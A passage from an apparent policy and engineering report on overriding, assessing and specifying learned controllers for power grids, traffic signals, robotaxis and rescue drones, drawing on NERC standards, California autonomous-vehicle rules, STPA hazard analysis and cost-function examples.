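Mushkani's proof omits the condition on demand, and the lemma can fail without it. Suppose group A needs 90 megawatt-hours in the first hour and group B needs 10, and the fallback cuts both by half. In the second hour, A needs 10 and B needs 90, and the fallback cuts both by a tenth. The ratio is 1 in each hour, but over the two hours A loses 46 of its 100 megawatt-hours and B loses 14 of its 100, so the ratio for the whole period is about 3.3.

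Real demand could produce a milder version of this if the worst shortages came when protected customers needed the most power. The fallback could avoid the problem by keeping a running total for each group and correcting any imbalance in later hours. Even then, the guarantee would limit only the difference between the groups, so both could lose half their electricity without violating it.

### Authority on a power grid

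*Transmission Operations*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires transmission operators to keep their part of the grid reliable by acting themselves or instructing others. They don't need a board vote or a disparity ratio to intervene. Power station operators and local distribution companies must follow their instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Anyone who cannot comply must inform the transmission operator.

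Those exceptions do not cover cases where a learned controller calculates a different action from the one instructed. If a wind farm's controller calculates that the farm should keep producing, the owner must still obey an instruction to reduce output. The owner therefore needs a way to override the controller, even though the standard does not mention learned controllers.

Reliability coordinators, which oversee wider areas, have a similar power to issue instructions under another NERC standard. If coordinators disagree about whether an emergency exists, NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators* requires those affected to carry out the plan of the one that identified the emergency, unless the plan would violate safety or legal requirements. This favours action, which makes sense when a false alarm leads to some redispatch and a missed emergency could black out a region.

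Most of the evidence comes after the order is given. Transmission operators must be able to produce dated logs, voice recordings or similar records of what they did, and a company that refused an instruction must show the requirement that justified its refusal. Mushkani's operator stop works in much the same way. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence before a 30-day hold, because a board has time to collect it and its decision affects people for longer.

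The grid rules also cover a conflict that Mushkani's proposal leaves open. A city official might order a pause when the engineer on duty believes that the fallback would overload a line that evening. Both need to know in advance whether the engineer may refuse. It would be sensible to borrow the grid rules' exception for safety, along with the duty to report a refusal at once.

### Emergency orders to driverless cars

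Emergency services commonly put one incident commander in charge of a disaster response. The commander might order a search drone to land so that a helicopter can approach, even if the drone's software gives no reason to stop. California spreads authority over driverless cars more widely. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets dispatchers, police officers and other first responders order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area.

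The official can identify the area by an address, a junction or coordinates. The official needs no measurement or prior approval, but there must be an emergency, which the law defines as a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. They also set how long the order lasts, based on a reasonable assessment, and can extend it. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulations that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, uses the same definitions.

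The company then has two minutes to pass the order on to its fleet, but no deadline for clearing the area. A stricter earlier draft of the regulations, shown in California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that issued the order allowed them to return. The department changed this after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

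Under the final rule, the closure order expires unless somebody extends it, so if an official is too busy to do that, cars could return while firefighters are still at work. The draft would have kept the area closed until somebody reopened it. That seems safer for a fire, since a longer detour usually does less harm than a blocked fire engine.

Officials also have some power over individual cars. The remote operator who answers a call must be able to stop a car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. The company must train police and firefighters to use any override system in the car. A company must certify that it meets these requirements before the department can renew or expand its permit. The certification does not cover the orders to avoid an area, which are in a separate part of the statute, but the department may have other ways to enforce those orders.

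Before sending such orders for the first time, an official must notify the company, which then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. If a city waits until a storm arrives to give notice, its dispatchers could have the authority to send orders but not know where to send them.

### Longer holds and the limits of city power

These emergency powers do not clearly cover planned events. After the gridlock on 4 July, San Francisco's mayor complained to the state that its rules did not adequately address major incidents, "planned or not" (ABC7 San Francisco). In October, city transit officials barred Waymo from picking up or dropping off passengers in some areas during Fleet Week (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). A festival scheduled in advance is hardly sudden or unexpected, so restrictions like these need another legal basis or the company's cooperation.

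A city has more control over systems it buys. *The urban right to AI* (2026) points out that cities can use contracts to define permitted uses and audit rights, and can create channels for complaints and remedies. A city could write Mushkani's three levels of override into a contract for traffic signals, but it has no such contract with a robotaxi company that only uses its streets.

The state can impose longer restrictions. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, explains that the department could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, so when cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, blocked emergency workers in 2023, it negotiated a voluntary 50% reduction in the fleet. The department can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours, a smaller operating area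 or a person in the car.

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo said that nobody was injured and no collision occurred at the construction site. The department could act without an injury because its definition of an imminent hazard requires only a substantial likelihood that severe injury may occur before an investigation is complete.

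Unlike a civic board hold, this restriction has no fixed end. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it remains until Waymo corrects the problems, and a company that wants the department to lift a restriction must submit data showing what it has fixed. Under Mushkani's 30-day limit, a controller could return when the time ran out, even if the fault remained. An open-ended hold avoids this but gives the regulator little reason to hurry, so a fixed date for reviewing the evidence would improve both kinds of hold.

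Representative Kevin Mullin has introduced a bill in Congress that supporters say would set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

### Strategic and mistaken overrides

In 2023, activists without any authority to do so stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, as the California State Assembly paper recounts. A false emergency order could affect many more vehicles, and a company has only two minutes to check who sent it and respond. The exchange of information before an official's first order is a good opportunity to agree on how the company will verify later ones.

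People authorized to order an override can also misuse that authority. Suppose residents persuade a civic board to pause a traffic controller because it sends cars past their homes. The fallback may send those cars down another street, whose residents did not know about the board's meeting. Mushkani acknowledges that real deployments will need safeguards against strategic overrides. The proposal's requirements for evidence, time limits and public logs offer some protection.

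A board must cite a monitor that has passed its threshold, which makes it harder for the board to do someone a favour. But whoever chooses the monitors and the designated groups influences which complaints can succeed. The rule also excludes harms that nobody measures. In Manchester, for example, a board could not order a hold to keep drivers out of residential streets unless the city had a monitor for traffic on those streets.

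Time limits reduce the harm from a mistaken override. If 20,000 vehicles a day used the simulated junctions, an extra 6 seconds each would add up to 33 hours of delay a day, or 100 hours over a 72-hour municipal pause. But without a rule about renewals, an engineer could keep the controller off indefinitely by ordering one four-hour stop after another. A city could prevent this by requiring the official to approve any second stop for the same reason.

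Public logs would reveal that pattern, and the board's annual statistics would show who uses the power most. The logs should also include refused requests and alarms that led to no action, because a record of overrides alone cannot show when somebody should have intervened and did not. If only overrides are logged, officials may find it safer to do nothing.

A log's definitions determine what it leaves out. California now requires companies to report how many minutes an immobilised car stood in a traffic lane and whether it blocked emergency workers. A car counts as immobilised only if a person has to drive or retrieve it. In almost all the stops during the power cut, nobody had to do either, so a company would not have to report similar stops, however long they lasted.

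## Assessing risk in the particular domain before deployment

In a domain-specific risk assessment, engineers, operators and people who know the area try to find failures, such as driverless cars blocking a street, before a controller goes into service. Somebody then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. California's reporting rules for driverless cars, by contrast, collect evidence of such failures after they happen.

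A benchmark score cannot replace a risk assessment of the particular domain. *RL2Grid* (2025), which researchers designed with grid operators, gives learned controllers standard tasks, actions and rewards so that people can compare training methods. A high score shows that a method copes well with those tasks, but it is weak evidence of how a controller will perform at a particular substation where one line feeds a hospital.

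General AI impact assessments are too broad because they cover matters such as transparency and ethics for every kind of AI. Leyli-abadi and colleagues found that decisions on railways, in air traffic control and on power grids had much in common, but their impacts were largely specific to each domain.

In a cybersecurity audit, specialists look for ways an attacker could take over or mislead the controller. Their findings belong in the assessment, but a learned controller can also black out a town when there has been no attack and every part works.

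### From the system boundary to a decision

The National Academies list eight steps in a functional safety assessment, the established procedure for systems whose failure can hurt people. For a learned controller, the work up to deployment can go as follows:

1. Draw the system boundary around everything that designers and operators can control, such as the controller, sensors, switches, staff and fallback.
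2. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths or a blackout, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
3. Identify the control actions that could cause those hazards.
4. Work out why the controller might take them.
5. Estimate how severe the harm would be and how often it would occur.
6. Set an acceptance criterion, which is the highest risk that people will tolerate.
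7. Collect evidence that the controller meets the criterion.
8. Record the residual risk, which is whatever remains after the safeguards.
9. Decide whether to deploy the controller, limit it or reject it.

Whoever sets the limit on tolerable risk has to do so before seeing the test results, because otherwise they can choose a limit that the controller passes. The National Academies describe tolerable risk as hard to define. It varies with the context, and engineers, companies, regulators and the public all need a say in it. Setting the limit too high endangers people, but a useful system can be blocked if the limit is too low.

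The first four steps can follow System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA treats accidents as failures of control, so it also covers accidents in which nothing breaks, whereas traditional methods often start with a broken part or a deviation from the specification. This makes STPA suitable for learned controllers, which can cause harm while doing exactly what they learned.

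A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to take it when the process needs it, take it when it is dangerous, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. A full description names the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because engineers would never give a controller an action that was always unsafe.

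Analysts using STPA assume the worst conditions. They keep an action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. STPA therefore does not supply the frequencies for step 5, which have to come from fault records, simulations and tests.

### A switching action that overloads a second line

Suppose three lines supply a town that needs 180 megawatts. They share the load equally, so each carries 60, and each can carry 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each. A learned controller opens line 3 to relieve congestion elsewhere. Lines 1 and 2 now carry 90 each, and every measured loading is still within its limit. Then lightning disconnects line 1, line 2 has to carry all 180 megawatts, and the town loses power when protection equipment disconnects line 2 too.

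In the handbook's form, the unsafe action is "the controller opens line 3 while lines 1 and 2 are the only other supply and the town needs more than 100 megawatts." The hazard is a grid on which one fault overloads another line. The same action is safe at night, when the town needs only 80 megawatts.

Engineers have studied switching as a remedy for overloads since at least 1980, according to *Power Grid Topology Control*, so banning it would remove a useful tool. But *Risk-based approach to the Optimal Transmission Switching problem* (2025) gives an example in which opening one line as a precaution causes the later loss of a second line to overload a third. It treats such an overload as unacceptable, even if improbable, because it could destroy equipment or kill people nearby. Repeating the precaution across a grid leaves separate pockets that each depend on a single line.

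One possible cause is a cost function that penalizes present overloads but ignores those that would follow a fault. Another is a training simulator that simulates too few faults. The shield in Malik's grid study, which checked loadings one step ahead, would probably have allowed the action. The assessment should therefore set a stricter requirement that the controller may open a line only if the remaining lines could carry the load after any single fault.

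### A signal plan that starves a crossing

Suppose a learned controller minimises vehicle delay at a junction beside a school. At 15:15 the main road is busy, so the controller keeps extending that road's green light while children wait to cross. The unsafe action is failing to give a walk signal within 90 seconds while people are waiting. The hazard is that some children lose patience and cross between moving cars. The conflict monitor in the cabinet would not detect the missing walk signal.

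The cost function may leave out pedestrians. The push button may also be broken, and if a broken detector reports zero, the controller receives the same input as it would from an empty pavement. Detector faults are common. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter sent no data and the others lost an average of 29% of their readings.

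*Sim2Signal* benchmarks how well learned signal controllers cope with differences between training and deployment. It covers only vehicles and leaves pedestrians to future work, so a city could pick the benchmark's best controller and still have no evidence of how that controller affects children at a crossing.

### A drone assignment that leaves a district unsearched

Suppose a program assigns six search drones to districts after a flood. It learned to maximise the number of people found per flight hour, so it sends the drones where emergency calls and social media posts are most frequent. One district produces no calls because the water has disabled its phone masts. The unsafe action is assigning no drone to that district while people there may need rescue. The hazard is that they are not found in time to survive.

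The search could also stop too soon. A drone might turn back with a low battery after covering half the district, and the program might mark the whole district as searched. In both cases the drones fly safely, so they would pass an aviation safety test. Somebody who knows that the silent district contains a care home might notice the fault at once.

### Why the three assessments differ

| | Grid switching | Traffic signals | Drone search |
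|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Network model, line limits, demand and fault records | Vehicle and pedestrian counts, detector faults, crash records | Maps of homes and care facilities, radio coverage, records of past searches |
| People | Protection engineers, control-room operators | Signal engineers, schools, disabled people's organisations | Search coordinators, drone pilots, local residents |
| Main test | Simulate every single fault after each permitted switching action | Run the real signal hardware with simulated traffic and broken detectors | Hold field exercises in which volunteers hide in places unknown to the program |

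Physical laws determine how power flows, so engineers can calculate the consequences of a switching action if their network model is correct. With 1,000 permitted actions and 1,000 possible faults, they need a million calculations for each level of demand, which is feasible with simplified equations. Traffic depends on how people behave, and a simulator may not include events such as a child running across the road on a red light. In a real search for missing people by drone, nobody may ever learn whom the drones missed, so only an exercise with a known number of volunteers can give a reliable miss rate.

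Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) found in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that what engineers struggle to specify also differs by domain. For driverless cars, the difficulties include traffic rules written for humans to interpret. For drones, the difficulty is how to handle situations beyond their training, and in disaster relief it is how machines should work with different groups of people. An engineer therefore cannot reuse a traffic controller's risk assessment for a drone by changing only the terminology.

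### Looking for unsafe actions in a trained policy

Engineers have to experiment to work out why a trained neural network might act unsafely because, unlike an ordinary controller, it has no rules they can inspect. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA for this purpose and tried it on a simulated delivery drone in a forest. They trained one policy for the whole flight but tested the navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing phases separately.

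In the obstacle avoidance tests, the drone started on one side of a tree, with its target on the other, and flew in wind of different speeds. It succeeded in every flight at wind speeds up to 2.25 metres per second, in 95% at 4.5, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of flights. Most failures happened because the drone did not turn by the right amount.

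Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those in training, including wind up to 4.5 metres per second. This conclusion is too generous, because even without wind the drone came closer to the tree than the 25-centimetre minimum required by their own analysis. The drone completed all 20 windless flights, but 20 flights are too few to rule out a high failure rate. A drone that fails on 13% of flights would still have about a 6% chance of completing all 20.

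The wind limit is still a useful kind of result, because a rescue service can measure the wind and keep the drone on the ground when it exceeds the limit. A warning that the policy "may be unreliable in adverse weather" would be much harder to apply. Senczyszyn and colleagues also retrained the drone with wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but have not published the results. They acknowledge that their method cannot find every hazard and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulator does not include.

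### Five stages of evidence

A controller can earn more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. For a traffic signal or grid controller, the stages are:

1. In simulation, engineers can test storms and broken equipment without endangering anyone.
2. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they connect the real signal cabinet or substation computer to a simulated process. This exposes slow responses and commands that the equipment refuses.
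3. Shadow mode, in which engineers only record the controller's decisions, exposes missing data and situations that the simulator lacked.
4. In the advice-only stage, operators see the controller's proposals and carry out those they accept, as they do with GridOptions.
5. Under limited control, the controller acts by itself on a small part of the system, in mild conditions and with a tested fallback. Google's cooling controller, for example, ran each plant only on alternate days during its trials.

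Shadow mode cannot show what the controller's decisions would have led to. Suppose the controller would have opened line 3 at 14:00, but the operators left it closed. All the data after 14:00 describe a grid with line 3 closed, so the controller bases its next decision on a state its own actions would not have produced. Shadow mode is good for checking individual decisions but can miss a harmful sequence of them.

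The advice-only stage also makes a controller look safer than it is, because people reject some of its mistakes. Engineers should record every rejected proposal and calculate what it would have done. If operators rejected 30 of 1,000 proposals, and 3 of the rejected proposals would have overloaded a line, a count of accidents would miss those 3 failures.

Each stage needs a condition for moving on and a condition for moving back. Without a condition for moving back, a controller that performs badly under limited control may stay in service because nobody has authority to return it to shadow mode.

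### How much performance changes outside the training simulator

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that a learned controller reduced average delay by 11 to 32% compared with well-tuned conventional signals that respond to traffic. The result comes from a simulated junction, and several recent studies suggest that such gains can shrink or disappear when conditions change.

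In *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in fast, simplified simulators and tested them in more realistic ones. The two tasks were controlling eight ramps onto an expressway in Changchun, China, and running a virtual power plant, a group of solar panels, batteries, electric cars and air-conditioning systems that one operator manages together.

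| Controller | Fall in traffic throughput | Rise in power plant's operating cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy that chooses every action | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Learned policy that coordinates ordinary controllers | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| Language model that coordinates ordinary controllers | 3.8% | 5.6% |

Of the three policies, the one that chose every action had the highest traffic throughput in the simple simulator and the lowest in the realistic one. A city that chose a controller by its score in the simple simulator would have picked the wrong one. In the realistic power simulator, the same policy cost 10.7% more to run than a conventional optimiser. The other two policies left the physical details to ordinary controllers, which probably explains why they lost less performance.

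Al Rafi and colleagues separated the sources of such losses in traffic control. They trained controllers in one simulator and used a second, SUMO, in place of the real street. They changed what the controller observed, how its commands took effect, how vehicles moved or what counted as good performance. The benchmark covers ten road networks based on five real places and includes 3,760 runs.

Delayed commands reduced performance the most. The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, but in this test a signal change took effect 20 to 60 seconds after the request, as can happen when a junction displays a countdown. By then the queue that prompted the request had changed. Methods that predicted the traffic when the command would take effect recovered most of the loss. Training with the delay but without this prediction helped much less.

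Broken sensors did less damage on average, but the standard remedies often made matters worse. A fixed-time plan uses no sensors, so these faults cannot affect it, which is a good reason to keep one as the fallback.

In some cases, the changes added hundreds or even thousands of seconds to the average journey. Before making them, the researchers had adjusted the two simulators to match, leaving a difference of at most 19 seconds. They consider this small, but on one network in Cologne the difference was 13.3 seconds on a journey of 42.1 seconds, or almost a third. Even carefully matched simulators can therefore differ by as much as the improvement expected from a learned controller.

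The figures for each setting come from a single training run, so the ranking of individual remedies is uncertain. The researchers also reported the average of each controller's five best evaluations, which is a deliberately lenient measure. A city can't count only a controller's best days, so it should expect worse performance than these averages.

None of these tests took place on a live road or grid, partly because outsiders often lack the data. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) used real hourly traffic counts and the real layout of a junction in Kuwait, but left several other settings at the simulator's defaults. The researchers needed measurements of queues and delays at the junction to validate the simulation in the field, but had only the total counts. A city that plans to buy a learned controller could start collecting those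 measurements a year before the purchase.

### Thirty thousand hours without a failure

Even a perfect record in service proves less than it seems to. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, engineers need a test so long that a controller with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

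$$e^{-\lambda T}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad T\ge\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

For a rate of 1 in 10,000 hours, which is also Mushkani's suggested threshold for the predicted hazard rate, $T$ is about 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years of continuous operation without a failure. If one failure occurs, the test has to last about 47,000 hours in total to support the same claim.

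Ten identical controllers at similar sites could complete 30,000 test hours in about four months, but those hours count in full only if the controllers fail independently. If one storm affects all ten, their results are closer to one test than to ten. A simulator could produce the hours in days, but the resulting failure rate would apply to the controller under simulated conditions.

The calculation also treats all hours alike, although a grid operator most needs the controller to work during storms. If storms account for 1% of the time, 30,000 hours include only 300 hours of storm. Those 300 hours without a failure support only the claim that the controller fails less than once in 100 storm hours. Its failure rate in storms might be a hundred times higher than its overall record suggests.

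The National Academies describe a promising method in which engineers divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, set stricter accuracy targets for those where mistakes do more harm, and verify each one separately. Engineers can then see bad results in rare conditions that a good average would hide. However, the method depends on the catalogue, and nobody can check before deployment whether it includes every important kind of novel condition.

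### Why disasters make the problem worse

Disasters are too rare for this kind of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a search program leaves out a district in fewer than 1% of disasters, a rescue service would need 299 disasters in a row without such an error. A region with two major floods a year would take almost 150 years to have that many.

The events also differ too much to count as repetitions of one test. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that emergencies vary in type, size, additional hazards, and the number and location of injured people. A drone program's success at finding people on roofs in ten floods does not establish that it can find them under rubble after an earthquake.

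Rescue services can learn more from each event by reconstructing past disasters and checking which districts the program would have left out. They can also run exercises designed to make it fail, for example by cutting off phone service in the district where most of the volunteers are hiding. Neither method produces a reliable failure rate, so the residual risk remains largely unknown. That is a good reason to limit what the program may decide. For instance, it could propose assignments, and a search coordinator would have to confirm that each district is either covered or deliberately left for later.

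### Safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. Several industries have their own versions or counterparts, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 62425 for railway signalling and DO-178C for aviation software. Engineers use a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 to specify how reliable a system has to be. Higher levels usually require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation.

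The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at a junction could need level 1 and electronic flight controls level 4. A city should not simply copy level 1 for a learned controller, because if one policy runs 200 junctions, a single flaw can affect all of them at once, unlike a fault in one ordinary signal cabinet.

These standards fit learned software poorly because they assume that engineers write a specification and then check the program against it. For a learned component, the training data take the place of the specification, and they are always incomplete. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which counts as excellent on a well-known image recognition benchmark, with the failure rates of critical subsystems, which are below one in a billion. They consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

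The comparison is loose, since one figure counts errors per image and the other describes the failure of an entire subsystem. It still supports their conclusion that the rest of the system must be able to handle a learned component's mistakes. For a grid controller, that means a tested fallback, an override channel and a shield that accounts for possible faults.

Standards bodies have started to address the problem, and in 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. According to the National Academies, the ISO and IEC committee for AI acknowledges that many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning, and some standards for particular domains forbid certain uses of it. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities. All three unsafe actions above are failures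 of this kind, so the standard's approach would be useful for grids and drones too.

The National Academies' central finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and rarely work together. As the examples above illustrate, either group can miss risks when it works alone. A machine learning researcher might report the average delay at the school crossing and overlook the children, while a safety engineer might check every relay in the cabinet but not the cost function.

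### Safety cases and the SAFE-RL questions

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every claim. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses this approach. For the grid controller, one claim might be that no single fault after a switching action will overload another line. The evidence would be the million simulated combinations and a hardware test in which the shield blocked the forbidden actions. The case would also state its assumptions, such as that the town never needs more than 200 megawatts. If a planned data centre would push demand above that limit, the operator would know which claim needs new evidence.

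People who write a safety case usually want to deploy the system, so they may collect evidence in favour of it and overlook evidence against it. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) warn that traditional safety cases can reinforce bias by affirming claims. Their alternative, SAFE-RL, replaces the claims with 17 questions under three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management and human control. Each answer needs supporting evidence.

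Three practitioners tried the questions on their own projects, two with drones and one with small ground vehicles. One question is how the system detects situations unlike its training. The first practitioner described a statistical measure of how far each observation lies from the training data. The second said they had no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already have some way of detecting anomalies. Another question is whether the system highlights critical information for a human overseer. The third practitioner replied that the deployment would have no overseer apart from the people training it.

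Those answers are revealing, and a regulator would want to follow up the last two. But the trial shows only that practitioners can answer the questions. Two of the three practitioners were co-authors, the third had helped to refine the questions, and nobody checked whether the process uncovered hazards that the projects had missed. The questions are also the same for every domain, so they would prompt a useful discussion of how the search program copes with unfamiliar conditions but would not lead anyone to consider the care home.

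As a stronger protection against bias, the National Academies recommend that a separate team verify the system and collect its own test data. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, since agreement between the teams is a sign that the requirements are sound. In the grid example, a second team that had not chosen the training scenarios would be more likely to think of lightning after a switching action. A small city may not be able to afford a second team, but several cities that buy the same signal controller could share one.

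### When to reopen the assessment

An assessment applies to one version of a controller in one setting. Retraining changes the policy, so the 30,000 hours of the old version do not support a claim about the new one. The new policy may perform better on average and still take an unsafe action that the old one avoided. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore repeat the hazard analysis after every change to the training.

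A complete reassessment after each change would be impractical for a controller like Google's, which retrained every day. It is more sensible to match the work to the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data with the same method, cost function and limits | Automatic tests of every known hazard, then a period in shadow mode |
| New cost function, sensors or permitted actions | The hazard analysis and all later steps |
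| New site, or a large change in demand or road layout | The hazard analysis, with data and people from that site |
| Different fallback, staffing or rules for human approval | The analysis of overrides, and a rehearsal |
| An accident, a near miss or a situation nobody had foreseen | The search for causes, the list of scenarios and the estimate of frequency |

When a controller is retrained daily, even the assessment in the first row takes too long if it requires weeks in shadow mode. The assessors would have to approve the retraining procedure instead of each new version. They could set limits outside the learned controller that no retraining can change, require each new version to pass the automatic tests, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

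Vendors' updates need particular attention because the operator may not know what has changed. Waymo's change after the San Francisco power cut reduced the number of human confirmations at dark signals, so it belongs in the fourth row even if the software update was small. A purchase contract can require the vendor to describe each update in these terms and let the operator delay it until the tests are complete.

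The National Academies call for a continuous "outer loop" in which operators detect new situations, collect data on them and retrain the system. A controller in a changing environment needs this loop. But each retrained version has a shorter operating record than the one it replaces, so frequent retraining leaves operators with little experience of any one version. An operator could reduce this problem by releasing updates twice a year and making urgent repairs in the shield, where engineers can check the change directly.

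### The paperwork objection

Such assessments can become mere paperwork. A company that has already bought a controller has good reason to produce a document that approves it, and a long document can reassure people who have not read it. More thorough methods also take more work. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) reports that a more formal way of searching for causes often catches flaws nobody knew about, but adds steps and rules that take longer to teach. Thomas helped develop STPA, so the paper's account of these drawbacks is more credible than its praise.

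There is a real risk that the assessment becomes paperwork with no effect on the decision to deploy, and longer forms would probably make this worse. Connecting every hazard to a test that the controller could fail helps. *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues, 2023) does this for voltage control on a local power network, combining System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with a structured way of describing experiments. The assessment has not influenced the decision if nobody can name a result that would have led them to reject or restrict the controller.

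The findings should also change the equipment or the way people use it. The wind limit for the drone is useful only if the rescue service grounds the drone when the wind exceeds it, and the rule about line 3 should be built into the shield as well as recorded in the file. A reader can judge an assessment fairly quickly by looking for such changes. If an assessment of a new and complex controller led to no new limits, extra tests or design changes, the assessors probably did not look hard enough.

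Operators can compare the assessment with what happens after deployment. If it predicted that people would have to override the controller about twice a month and they do so ten times a month, the difference shows that the assessors misunderstood the controller or its surroundings, even if nobody has been hurt. Operators can make this comparison only if the assessment contains numbers and they keep records of the same quantities.

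## Cost specifications and the case for publishing them

The signal controller beside the school could pass every electrical test and still leave children waiting, because its cost function left out pedestrians. A parent who read that function would probably have noticed the omission. The main argument for publishing cost specifications is that people who live with a controller often know what its cost function leaves out, as Manchester's engineers did when Green Light counted only how often cars stopped. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that developers often specify machine learning applications by measures of efficiency that have little connection to what the people affected need.

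### What an outsider needs to see

A statement that a controller "minimises delay and emissions" is of little use, because it leaves open whose delay counts and how much exhaust is worth a minute of waiting. A good test is whether a stranger could take one day's records, calculate the day's cost and get the same figure as the operator. For the line that carries wind power to a town, the specification could read as follows:

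| Item | Entry for the wind power line |
|---|---|
| Terms | Redispatch |
| Units | Number of quarter-hours in which the controller orders a redispatch |
| Weights | €1,000 for each |
| Constraints | At most two overloaded quarter-hours a day, on average |
| Penalties for breaking them | €1,000 for each overloaded quarter-hour, as set at the end of training |
| Horizon | One day in steps of a quarter-hour, with no discount for later costs |
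| Data | Line sensors; six years of wind and demand records for training |
| Who chose the values | Protection engineers set the overload limit; the finance department estimated the cost of redispatch |

The form of a constraint needs as much care as the number in it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits on an average, limits on the probability of an event, and limits that apply to every step or run. "At most two overloads a day on average", "no overload on 95% of days" and "no overload at any time" are different constraints, and a controller can satisfy one while violating another.

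The time horizon can also include an unstated choice about how much future harm counts. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter-hour, an overload three hours away counts for only 28% of one happening now, since $0.9^{12}\approx 0.28$. A controller trained this way would delay an expensive remedy that a controller with no discount would apply immediately.

Software often rescales the cost terms before adding them up. If a traffic controller divides delay by 100 seconds and the number of stops by 10, then gives both a weight of 1, one stop counts as much as 10 seconds of delay. Nobody could tell this from the weights alone. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey about language models, recommends documenting thresholds, normalisation and aggregation methods as versioned parts of the reward, and this advice applies equally well to a substation controller.

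### A 1% difference between two feeders

A feeder is a line that supplies one district. Suppose two feeders each serve a demand of 8 megawatts, and a shortage forces the controller to cut 6 megawatts for an hour. The cost function values lost supply at €1,000 per megawatt-hour on feeder A and €1,010 on feeder B. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the cuts in megawatts, the controller solves

$$\min_{x_A,x_B}\ 1000\,x_A+1010\,x_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_A+x_B=6,\quad 0\le x_A,x_B\le 8.$$

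The cheapest option is to cut all 6 megawatts from feeder A, which costs €6,000. Splitting the cut equally between the feeders would cost €6,030. To save €30, the controller puts the whole shortage on one district, and it will do the same in every later shortage until somebody changes the weights. If the shortage grows to 10 megawatts, feeder A reaches its limit and loses all 8, and feeder B loses the remaining 2.

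The weights might come from a survey of what customers would pay to avoid a power cut. No such survey is accurate to 1%, so an error far too small to measure can change which district loses power.

This happens because the cost is linear, so the eighth megawatt cut from a feeder costs the same as the first. If the engineers squared each cut before applying the same weights, the controller would take 3.015 megawatts from A and 2.985 from B. A specification that listed the weights without the formula would therefore mislead readers, because €1,000 and €1,010 look like equal treatment. GridOptions reduces this sensitivity by using many random sets of weights.

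Traffic researchers have run into the same problem. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) reports that small differences in a reward's weights could lead to dramatically different results, and that there was no principled way to choose them. It adds that maximising these weighted rewards does not necessarily minimise travel time.

### Twenty cars and one bus

Suppose 20 cars approach a junction on the main road while one bus waits on a side street. The controller can give only one road a green light, and vehicles on the other road will wait 30 seconds.

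If 20 cars and one bus reach a junction together, a signal controller may have to delay either the cars or the bus by 30 seconds. If its cost function counts vehicles, delaying the cars adds 600 vehicle-seconds and delaying the bus adds 30, so the cars go first. If it counts people, with 1.3 in each car and 40 in the bus, delaying the cars adds $20\times1.3\times30=780$ person-seconds and delaying the bus adds 1,200, so the bus goes first. A brochure would use the same phrase, "minimises delay", for both cost functions.

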